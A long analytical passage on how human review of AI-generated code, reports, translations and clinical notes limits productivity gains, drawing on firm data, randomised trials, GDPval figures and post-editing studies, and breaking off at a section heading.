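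This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, and that this has little to do with its growth. But nobody chose the dates at random. If a firm brings in agents while it is reorganising its engineering teams, the estimated effect of the agents will include the effect of the reorganisation.

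The firms are also unusual because they pay for engineering analytics. Woodruff suspects they are more disciplined than most. If so, their reviewers may also be more careful.

### More code and slightly more finished work

The table shows the two versions' estimates of the effects of adopting agents. The August figures on review come from an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

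| Measure | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved tasks | no significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Length of review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The August version measured review time until the code was merged, while the November version measured it until a reviewer approved the code, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

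The two versions also differ on finished work. The August estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved tasks, but the November version estimates a rise of 13.7 percent. The November data cover five more months, so newer agents may have helped firms finish more. But the set of firms also changed, and the November result is only borderline statistically significant. The common summary that agents produce more code but no more software fits the August version better than the November one.

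Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code but don't carry out whole tasks, had smaller effects than agents. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but neither increase was statistically significant. Their effect on resolved tasks was close to zero in both versions.

Resolved tasks are a weak measure of output because a task can be anything from a small correction to a month's work. If engineers took on bigger tasks once they had agents, a count would miss the improvement. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change. Neither measure shows whether the finished software was useful to customers.

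The firms did not noticeably cut jobs either. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment. The estimate for engineers is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent.

### Waiting time and working time

The 56 percent increase in review time includes time when nobody is reading the code, so it does not measure effort. According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the "active review" that followed took 58.5 percent longer. The whole period grew by 56.1 percent, less than either part, so Chen and Stratton must have averaged the three figures differently or calculated them from different sets of pull requests.

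Even in active review, reviewers probably don't spend all of the time reviewing. GitHub records when people comment on code and approve it, but not how long they read. Between a first comment and an approval, the author may be making corrections or the reviewer may be busy with something else.

For example, a pull request might wait 20 hours for a reviewer's first comment and another five hours for approval, although the reviewer spends only 30 minutes on it. If both waits grow by 60 percent, approval comes 15 hours later, but the reviewer may still spend 30 minutes.

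Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who described this kind of delay. The engineer could produce changes quickly, but only one senior colleague could approve them, and that colleague looked at them about once a week. The interview appears in *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-generated article about the August version.

The best available figure for effort is the November version's estimate that review labour rose by 43.4 percent. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent, so if labour means working time, each one took only about 6 percent longer to review. Most of the extra review work would then come from the larger number of pull requests, and very little from closer checking of each one.

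### Why reviewers send more code back

Reviewers also asked for corrections more often. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests on which they requested changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13 percent before firms adopted agents. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so the increase was not simply due to reviewers having more lines to read.

A firm that handled 100 pull requests a week before adopting agents would have requested changes on 13 of them. With agents, it would handle 123 and request changes on about 31. Most of that increase comes from the higher rate of requested changes, since the extra volume alone would have raised the number only to 16. The number that passed without requested changes would have risen only from 87 to about 92, which may help to explain why finished work grew so little.

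Pipeline Mag concludes that agents produce worse drafts. In Chen and Stratton's own model, too, AI can affect the quality of code as well as the speed of writing it. But reviewers may also have become stricter. After AI-generated code caused outages at the junior engineer's firm, the firm required senior approval for such code. Under such a rule, reviewers could request more changes even if the code was as good as before.

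The 35 percent rise in comments is harder to interpret because AI reviewers wrote 23.3 percent of all review comments by March 2026. If 100 comments became 135 and AI wrote 23.3 percent of them, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. AI comments can explain the increase only if Chen and Stratton included them in the 35 percent.

Worse drafts also don't necessarily add much work for the reviewer, who may spot a serious fault within a minute and send the code back for the author or the agent to correct. This would fit the small increase in review labour per pull request, although the reviewer still has to check the corrected version.

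Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff had earlier written that most teams using AI approve code without proper checking and that their software breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the revised paper, and now thinks that reviewers are catching the extra faults. That is plausible, but bug reports cover only the faults that people notice and report. The paper has no data on outages, so it could have missed a small number of serious failures.

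### Who does the extra work

Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent while review labour rose by 43.4 percent. Whether a firm saves effort overall depends on how much reviewing it did before. The table applies these changes to an invented team that used to spend 100 hours on coding and 20 on review to finish 100 tasks.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 h | 77 h |
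| Review | 20 h | 29 h |
| Total | 120 h | 106 h |
| Tasks finished | 100 | 114 |
| Time per task | 72 min | 56 min |

The team saves 22 percent of its time per task, or 12 percent if the uncertain rise in finished tasks isn't real. A team that already spent more than 52 hours on review for every 100 on coding would need more total hours than before. The calculation leaves out meetings, planning, and any time spent instructing agents that isn't counted in the estimate of coding labour.

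Coding agents save effort for the people who write code but add work for reviewers. Firms spread some of that work by asking more people to review. In the August version, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14 percent. If the same rise holds in the November data, and the number of workers stayed the same, each reviewer's load still rose by about 26 percent.

Review work is hard to spread across more people because reviewers need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. A newly hired engineer can start using an agent at once but may need months to learn a large system well enough to approve changes to it. Senior engineers are therefore likely to do much of this work.

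Public pull requests offer further evidence on how people check AI-written code, but the results differ by agent. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) compares how long pull requests by people and by agents stayed open on GitHub. Accepted pull requests by GitHub Copilot stayed open for 17.2 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for those by people. Pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, however, went through about ten times faster than human ones.

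Neither figure measures effort, for the same reason as in the Jellyfish data. A developer who uses Codex may also have read the code before opening the pull request, in which case the measured time excludes most of the checking. Or people may approve Codex's work without reading it carefully, a possibility the paper raises. People closed rejected pull requests from most of the agents sooner than rejected ones from humans, so a bad draft doesn't necessarily take long to dismiss.

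*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists many more such disagreements. Some studies find that AI-written pull requests are larger than human ones, while others find that they are smaller. Studies also differ on how often people accept them and how much effort review takes. Many of these studies use the same public dataset, but with different agents, projects and cut-offs. An average across all AI-written code is therefore of little use to a firm that wants to know what its own reviewers will face.

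### A randomised test at Meta

A trial at Meta shows that AI can slow reviewers down even when it is meant to help the code's author. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests code when a reviewer asks for a change. The code's author can accept the suggestion or write something else.

Before introducing the tool, Meta ran a randomised trial comparing reviews with and without its AI suggestions. The researchers tracked how long reviewers actively examined the code, how long it spent in review, and the total time until the pull request closed. Reviews took more than 5 percent longer when reviewers could see the suggestions. The researchers found that reviewers were checking the AI's code, although the pull request's author decided whether to use it.

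In a second trial, Meta showed the suggestions to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. Reviewers had probably spent most of the extra time on code that nobody used, since authors applied only about a fifth of the suggestions even from Meta's best model.

With this change, reviewers can still check the suggestions an author accepts, because those become part of the pull request. Authors have to judge every suggestion anyway, so letting them do it first saves reviewers from reading code that the author would reject.

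The 5 percent slowdown is small compared with the changes in Chen and Stratton's data, but the evidence for its cause is stronger because Meta assigned the conditions at random. However, Meta's experiment tested short suggested corrections, and a reviewer who has to approve an agent's whole pull request can't collapse it from view.

### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further, until a project published a new version. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison because many might have been using AI privately.

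The study separates three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code edits.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
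| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The three effects on commits add up to the study's headline figure of 180 percent, and the effects on releases add up to 30 percent. The release total excludes autonomous agents because Demirer and colleagues could not measure their effect on releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 145 percent, still almost five times the rise in releases. Both totals also combine results from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

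The gains are averages of each developer's percentage change, so people who write little code count as much as those who write a lot. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. The total amount of code therefore grew by a smaller percentage than the average gain.

Some of the increase in commits may have happened without AI, because people tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two products that don't use AI. There was no lasting rise in commits after developers bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but commits rose by 23 percent after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may make people more productive, so the effect of timing is probably smaller than 23 percent and can't account for most of the increase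 after AI adoption.

The evidence on releases is much weaker. A release counts the same whether it contains a single correction or a year's work, and many projects never publish formal releases. The study could include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about one in eight of those who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent. Results also varied by tool, with releases rising 29 percent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Some effects may take longer than 30 weeks to appear, since releases rose only gradually after adoption.

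Still, the difference between lines of code and releases is large enough to affect any claim that measures productivity in code. For example, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic may have brought a much smaller rise in finished work.

App stores show a similar gap between production and use. Before the spring of 2025, Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. In April 2026, it added about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings increased from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or users haven't found them.

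### How a fixed human stage limits output

Suppose a team writes 10 pull requests a day and its reviewers have time to check 12. With agents, the team writes 30. If the reviewers work as before, they can still approve at most 12, so finished work rises by only 20 percent and the queue grows by 18 pull requests a day. If AI-written pull requests take 20 percent longer to check, the reviewers can handle only 10, and finished work doesn't rise.

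In this example, extra code can't replace any of the reviewers' time. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means production needs the two in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next. In their model, if the output of the earlier stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

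(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1 percent increase in the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75 percent. The table compares the result with the one for an elasticity of 1, where the growth factor is *A* to the power of 0.75.

| Output of the earlier stage | Gain at the next stage, elasticity 0.25 | Gain at the next stage, elasticity 1 |
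|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 43% | 68% |
| Ten times as much | 59% | 462% |
| Unlimited | 59% | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.25, the first doubling of code helps a good deal, but further code adds almost nothing unless people also put more effort into the next step. The model has five steps between lines of code and releases, and this limit applies at each one, so a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

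Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.25 from the effects of autocomplete alone, which helps only with writing code, so it does not measure how much agents can achieve. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, roughly twice what the model predicts from their effect on lines of code. This is probably because they also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

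The estimate is also rough. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to the results for five stages and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive. A blog post about the study, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), questions the idea of a production line, because programmers don't work through the stages in order and one commit often changes fifty files. The post still accepts that human approval and coordination hold up work at the later stages.

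Firms can also add human effort, which the calculation holds fixed. If the reviewers in the example spent 43 percent more time on review, as in Chen and Stratton's estimate, they could check 17 pull requests a day instead of 12. Finished work would then rise by 70 percent, still far less than the increase in code.

Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review improves only at its current pace, software output rises by 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341 percent. These projections depend on how quickly agents improve, but they show why firms have a strong incentive to speed up review.

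Better tests and smaller changes can reduce the time to approval by making careful review faster. A firm can also reduce it by having people check code less before approving it. Demirer and colleagues rule out this second approach by assuming in their model that unreviewed AI output is worth nothing, but real reviewers can approve code they have barely read.

Speed targets add to the temptation to check less. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, study a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A firm can reach such a target by doing careful reviews faster or by checking less, and the number of merged pull requests doesn't show which.

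## Reports, analyses and clinical text drafted by AI

A reviewer has to read an AI-written legal memo or budget report, and often its source documents, because it can't be checked by running tests as code can. Figures from OpenAI's GDPval suggest that trying a model first saves time once the reviewer can accept more than about 28 percent of its drafts. In a comparison on the same set of tasks, professionals who used AI took 23 percent less time than those who didn't. Doctors who edited machine-written consultation notes took 36 percent less time in a very small test, in which they had already heard what the patient said.

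### How many drafts have to be good enough

GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the finished products include spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

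To estimate the effect on working time, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

running the model + review + (1 − acceptance rate) × time from scratch.

The 220 tasks take an average of 404 minutes from scratch, according to estimates by the experts who wrote them. Review took an average of 109 minutes, which software recorded while the graders worked. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was about 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes per task. Trying it breaks even when the accepted drafts save as much time as it takes to run the model and review all of its drafts:

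acceptance rate × 404 = 4.5 + 109.

This gives an acceptance rate of 28 percent.

Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work to the expert's, as the acceptance rate. GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent. In a later conference poster, Patwardhan, Dias and Proehl reported about 74 percent for the best model, counting ties as well as wins. The table uses GPT-5's running time for all three rates.

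| Minutes per task | 28% accepted | 39% accepted | 74% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Review | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing rejected work | 290 | 246 | 105 |
| Total | 404 | 360 | 219 |
| Time saving | 0% | 11% | 46% |

An expert loses time by trying a weak model first. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, so trying it first would take 464 minutes, 15 percent longer than working alone.

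The rates of 39 and 74 percent are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports wins and wins plus ties separately. The 74 percent rate also doesn't cover the newest systems. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's scores on another test.

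An expert could also rerun the model until a draft was good enough. If every attempt had the same chance of success, this would take an average of 291 minutes with GPT-5, 28 percent less than working from scratch. With GPT-4o, it would take more than twice as long as working from scratch.

But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI's energy use, ran the open model GLM 5.2 on the 220 tasks and had another AI model compare its work with an expert's. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on about 58 percent of tasks. Two attempts at the same task got the same verdict 78 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if attempts were independent. This implies that after a failure, a second attempt succeeded only about a quarter of the time, slightly below the break-even rate for GPT-5.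 A second attempt would probably do better if an expert told the model what was wrong with the first draft.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 109 minutes may be a poor estimate of how long review takes at work. GDPval's graders read at least two versions of the same product and had to justify their ranking in detail, while an ordinary reviewer reads only one. But a grader can pick the better of two reports without confirming every figure, and an expert's version to compare makes it easier to notice what the model left out.

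The time needed to do the tasks from scratch is also uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the break-even rate to 20 percent. If the experts overestimated and the true average was 5 hours, the rate would rise to 38 percent.

Using average times probably overstates the time saved, because models did best on tasks of less than two hours. Suppose half the tasks take 108 minutes and half take 700, and the expert accepts 54 percent of the short ones and 24 percent of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but redoing the rejected work takes 291 minutes per task instead of 246, which eliminates GPT-5's saving of 11 percent.

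The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, because every GDPval task comes with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. If an expert spent 30 minutes writing out the context for each task, the saving with GPT-5 would fall from 11 to about 3 percent.

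Other assumptions make the saving look too small. The imagined expert throws away every rejected draft, although a real one could often correct it, and rejects anything that a human did better, even if it is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a further group of experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. Nearly half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", 29 percent were bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining 23 percent the rater preferred GPT-5's version.

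A reviewer who kept everything that was at least acceptable would therefore keep about 82 percent of GPT-5's work and save 54 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, with the same model and the same review time. Much of the saving depends on the reviewer's standard, as it did for the translators who accepted more or fewer drafts unchanged.

The formula's most serious omission is wrong work that the reviewer accepts. It assumes that the reviewer's verdict is always right, but GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. About 3 percent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is about two in every hundred of all the products GPT-5 made. At an acceptance rate of 39 percent, an expert saves 44 minutes per task, or 73 hours over a hundred tasks. Accepting both catastrophic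 products would cancel that saving if each took 37 hours to fix.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of such mistakes. They also leave out the checking that an expert's own work would normally get and the chance that the expert's work is bad too. Both of these omissions make unaided work look better than it is.

### Experts who did the tasks with AI

Zeinali and colleagues had completion times for 220 tasks, each done by one expert without AI and by a different expert using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 through the ordinary chat website. The times with AI included prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

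The experts who used AI took about 23 percent less time on average, with occupations weighted by their economic importance, but AI users can take longer on some tasks. Their times include waiting for the model, when they could have done something else, so the saving in active work may be larger. Different people worked in each condition, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the AI.

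The faster work seems to have been at least as good. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided ones, which suggests that the assisted work was better. However, an AI model judged these comparisons, and it may favour work that resembles AI output. Human experts checked 32 of its verdicts on GLM 5.2 and agreed with 23.

Zeinali and colleagues also estimate that GLM 5.2 would save 1.64 hours per task if it did the tasks alone. They count the expert's full time as saved for each success and nothing for each failure, but do not subtract the time needed to check which tasks succeeded. In GDPval, review took 1.8 hours on average, more than the entire estimated saving. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight the occupations differently, but it shows that leaving out review time can change the conclusion.

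Their data also show how quick review must be in different fields for the model to save effort. If the expert redoes every failed task, review must take less time than the model's success rate multiplied by the expert's time on the tasks the model gets right. The last column of the table gives this limit, ignoring time spent waiting for the model.

| Field | Success rate | Expert's time on successful tasks | Longest review that breaks even |
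|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 69% | 6.1 h | 253 min |
| Management | 79% | 3.4 h | 160 min |
| Business and finance | 57% | 3.3 h | 114 min |
| Office administration | 38% | 3.3 h | 76 min |
| Healthcare | 28% | 3.0 h | 51 min |
| Law | 60% | 1.3 h | 47 min |

The model succeeded about as often in law as in business and finance, but the legal tasks it got right were short, which leaves little time for checking. A lawyer who has to look up every case a memo cites could easily need more than 47 minutes. The differences between fields are very uncertain because each occupation has only five tasks. GLM 5.2 succeeded on one of five tasks for registered nurses and four of five for nurse practitioners.

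Newer models still fall short on some office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against a list of requirements. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

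The time an editor needs to finish a draft that scores 65 percent depends on what is missing, so the score is not an acceptance rate. Adding captions and formatting might take ten minutes, but if the missing third is the main argument of a research article, the editor may have to start again.

### Reviewers who already know the source

A summary is quick to check only for someone who knows the original. Suppose a report takes 100 minutes to read and another 30 to summarize, while an AI-written summary takes 10 minutes to correct. A reviewer who has already read the report saves 20 of the 30 minutes, or 67 percent. A reviewer who hasn't must read it first, so the total time falls only from 130 minutes to 110, or 15 percent.

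The second reviewer can appear to save 92 percent by correcting the summary without reading the report. This might catch clumsy sentences and contradictions, but it can't reveal important findings that the summary omits or claims that go further than the report. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (Thareja, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which summaries by language models overgeneralised research findings nearly five times as often as summaries by people.

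Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, suggest that this is why post-editing has not become common for document summaries. They expected it to work better for consultation notes, in which a doctor records the patient's symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. The doctor who checks the note was at the consultation and already remembers it.

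They tested this with three doctors at Babylon Health, a British healthcare company, using recordings of three mock consultations. The doctors listened to each recording and wrote the part of the note that covers the patient's history and examination. They then edited three other versions of it, two written by language models and one by the doctor who held the consultation. The researchers told the participants that all three were machine-written. The table shows the average times, calculated from the individual results.

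| Doctor | Writing the note | Editing a machine-written note | Time saving | Editing the colleague's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 min 31 s | 1 min 23 s | 61% | 53 s |
| B | 3 min 54 s | 3 min 37 s | 7% | 2 min 55 s |
| C | 3 min 9 s | 1 min 41 s | 46% | 1 min 14 s |
| All | 3 min 34 s | 2 min 18 s | 36% | 1 min 44 s |

Doctor C's averages cover only two consultations. In the third, a doctor found one of the generated notes so bad that they pasted in their own note instead of editing it, and that consultation has no editing times. If both generated notes for it are counted as rewritten from scratch, the overall saving falls from 36 to 31 percent, or slightly less once reading time is included.

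The doctors differed from each other more than the notes did. Doctor A wrote short notes and changed the drafts only when something was seriously wrong, while Doctor B edited extensively. Doctor B spent 4 minutes 17 seconds editing one of the colleague's notes, almost as long as writing that note from scratch. A better model would therefore save less time for a doctor like B than for one who accepts other people's style. The times don't show whether Doctor B was fussy or Doctor A missed errors.

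The test probably doesn't predict how much time doctors would save in a real clinic. The doctors always wrote their own note first, so they had already decided what belonged in it when they edited the others. This could have made editing faster, or slower if the draft didn't match their style. They also listened to someone else's consultation instead of holding their own. The language models were much weaker than current ones. The average saving, 76 seconds on one part of a note, is also small compared with a consultation of about ten minutes. One doctor thought that editing was faster but took more mental effort, because it meant reading the draft critically as well as remembering the consultation.

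A visit note is easier to check straight after the patient leaves, while the doctor still remembers the visit. A doctor who checks twenty notes in the evening may have to listen to recordings or trust the drafts. The effort of checking drafted replies to patients' messages also varies. The doctor has to read the message anyway, so a draft about opening hours or a common side effect takes seconds to check. If the draft mentions a test result or a dose, the doctor has to open the patient's record, and checking the reply can take as long as writing it.

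Having to read the source limits the time saved, even when the source is only one sentence long. In *Time Is Effort*, eight professional editors corrected 5,789 English sentences, some directly and some after a grammar tool had made a first pass. Different editors worked on different versions of the same sentence. They averaged 31.2 seconds per sentence without a tool and 26.8 or 27.5 seconds with one, depending on the tool, a saving of 12 to 14 percent.

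The editors saw the original sentence beside the tool's version, so they had more to read. A significant part of their effort went into deciding whether a sentence needed correction. The final versions scored slightly better on standard tests of grammar correction when a tool had made the first pass, so the saving does not seem to have come from careless editing.

### Checking a data analysis

Few studies of long reports and data analyses time the checking. GDPval measures how long experts take to grade finished work, and the 23 percent saving covers everything from the prompt to the last correction. Neither figure separates the time an analyst spends reading the draft, checking the numbers against the data and correcting mistakes. Studies of how people check AI-written analyses give some idea of the work involved, but not of how long it takes.

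In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a recent task for which they had used AI to write code. The most common tasks included preparing data, drawing graphs and running statistical analyses. When asked how they had decided whether the result was acceptable, 53 percent said they ran the code. Only 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned a check by another person. The true shares may be higher, because the study counted only what people mentioned.

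Running the code takes little time, but it mainly shows that the code runs without errors. If an analyst asks for average spending per customer and the AI joins two tables in a way that counts some customers twice, the code can still run and produce a believable average. To find the mistake, the analyst has to count the rows before and after the join or calculate the average another way, which means repeating part of the analysis.

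People seem to check the data behind an AI-generated analysis mainly when they already suspect a problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated analyses. The analysts first looked at the steps the AI had taken, then turned to the data once something looked wrong. A mistake that produces a plausible result is therefore less likely to prompt a check of the data.

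O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable link between how confident researchers were in their checking and how they said they checked. Researchers who trusted the tool, or their own ability to do the task alone, were more confident. Less experienced programmers tended to trust the AI more than themselves.

Checking is easier when the answer is already known. Thareja and colleagues used Claude to repeat published experiments on computer networks, molecular simulation and genetics. They estimate that this reduced the effort by a factor of four to six. They did all the work with AI, so the estimate presumably depends on their judgment of how long the work would have taken without AI.

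Their method made some of the checking easy. The AI first wrote a plan for each experiment, and a researcher corrected it before any code existed, so the researcher could catch a wrong statistical test or a missing dataset without reading code. At the end, the researchers could compare the results with the published ones, which an analyst with a new question cannot do.

Even with these advantages, the work needed a reviewer who knew the field. In one of the network experiments, files labelled as results for version 2 of a protocol came from a system that was closer to version 3. Thareja and colleagues therefore did not count them as direct evidence about version 2, but someone who trusted the labels could have. The AI was good at installing software and fixing errors, but struggled with parts of the analysis where nobody had written down the order of the steps.

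### Rework passed on to colleagues

When an author doesn't check an AI draft properly, a colleague may have to. "Workslop" is a recent word for AI-made documents that look finished but leave the recipient to work out what is missing or wrong. Suppose an employee saves an hour by having AI write a project plan, but three colleagues each spend 25 minutes trying to understand it. The colleagues spend 75 minutes in total, so the company loses 15 minutes overall, but a study that timed only the author would record a saving of an hour.

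*Measuring the Real Value of AI*, a survey by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, covers AI output in general. It found that 85 percent of employees save between one and seven hours a week with AI, but that rework takes up 37 percent of the time saved. Employees spend about a week and a half per year fixing AI output.

These figures are roughly consistent. A week and a half of work is 60 hours. If that is 37 percent of the time saved, employees save 162 hours a year before rework and 102 hours after it, which is about two hours a week.

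The result still depends on two estimates that people find hard to make. An employee may remember an afternoon spent rewriting a bad report, but has to guess how long the report would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial got this kind of guess wrong. Surveys are better evidence that poor AI-made work is common than of how many hours people lose to it. An average per employee also can't show whether people are repairing their own drafts or somebody else's.

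## What reviewers miss, and a trial where less reading found more cancers

Estimates of rework include only the errors somebody noticed. When researchers counted the errors themselves, they found that people correcting machine translations had failed to fix 28 to 56 percent, depending on the study and the group. Results were better in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, where radiologists with AI support did 44 percent fewer readings and found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without AI. The AI estimated which images needed a second reader, rather than producing a draft for radiologists to correct.

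### Detection rates and the cost of missed errors

A detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is something correct that the reviewer treats as an error. The detection rate and the number of false alarms can each mislead without the other. For example, a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to know how many errors there were. They can plant errors, ask someone else to search for them, or wait for the missed ones to turn up later. Without that number, they can't easily tell careful checking from careless checking, because either could produce faster revision of post-edited text or an unchanged number of bug reports.

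The time balance for review then needs another term, the expected cost of missed errors:

errors per draft × (1 − detection rate) × cost of each missed error.

Work done from scratch needs a similar term, because people also make mistakes. In an invented example, a task takes 120 minutes from scratch. On average, half of the machine drafts contain a serious error, and each error that gets through adds 300 minutes of work later.

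| | From scratch | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 120 min | 72 min | 57 min |
| Detection rate | – | 80% | 60% |
| Errors left per task | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| Total | 135 min | 102 min | 117 min |
| Saving in working time | – | 40% | 53% |
| Saving in total | – | 24% | 13% |

Spending an extra 15 minutes checking each task prevents an average of 0.1 errors per task. The quick reviewer skips this checking but saves less time overall if a missed error takes more than 150 minutes to deal with later.

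The time spent on false alarms is already included in checking and correcting. If the reviewer replaces something correct with something wrong, the new error counts as one of the errors left. The calculation works best for mistakes that somebody can later repair, and is less useful for a missed cancer, which saved minutes can't make up for.

### Errors left in post-edited translations

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* counts what people did with each machine error. Three commercial systems translated 24 English abstracts of research articles on language technology into French. Experts in language technology edited the drafts, and so did a group of translators, linguists, students and teachers, whom the paper calls "translators". The researchers then labelled the errors in the drafts and in both edited versions.

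| | Language technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final texts | 131 | 190 |

The percentages are shares of the machine's errors. The paper gives lower correction rates, 53 and 45 percent, because its totals also include changes to text that was already correct.

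The experts also changed correct text more often than the translators did, 132 times compared with 75. They made it wrong in 33 cases, and the translators did so in 26. The experts found more errors, but they also raised more false alarms if every change to correct text counts as one. Most of these changes did no harm to the translation, though they presumably took time.

Subject knowledge probably explains much of the difference in detection. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own publications, so many knew what the text should say. Translators left an average of 2.6 terminology errors per text, while the experts left 1.6. The experts were weaker in other ways, and their most frequent errors included omissions and overly literal translations.

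The comparison is weak evidence about translators in general. The whole project included only four translators, compared with 16 experts. All the most serious errors left after editing, those that made the content false or unusable, were in a single text edited by one translator.

The study also suggests that automatic scores are a poor check on reviewers. The machine drafts averaged 62 on a scale that weighted errors by severity. That average rose to 87 after experts edited the drafts and to 78 after translators did. COMET, a widely used automatic quality score, rose by less than one point for either group, although the COMET scores came from a larger set of texts. A company that relied on COMET would have seen little benefit from the editing and little difference between experts and translators.

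#### Planted errors and markings

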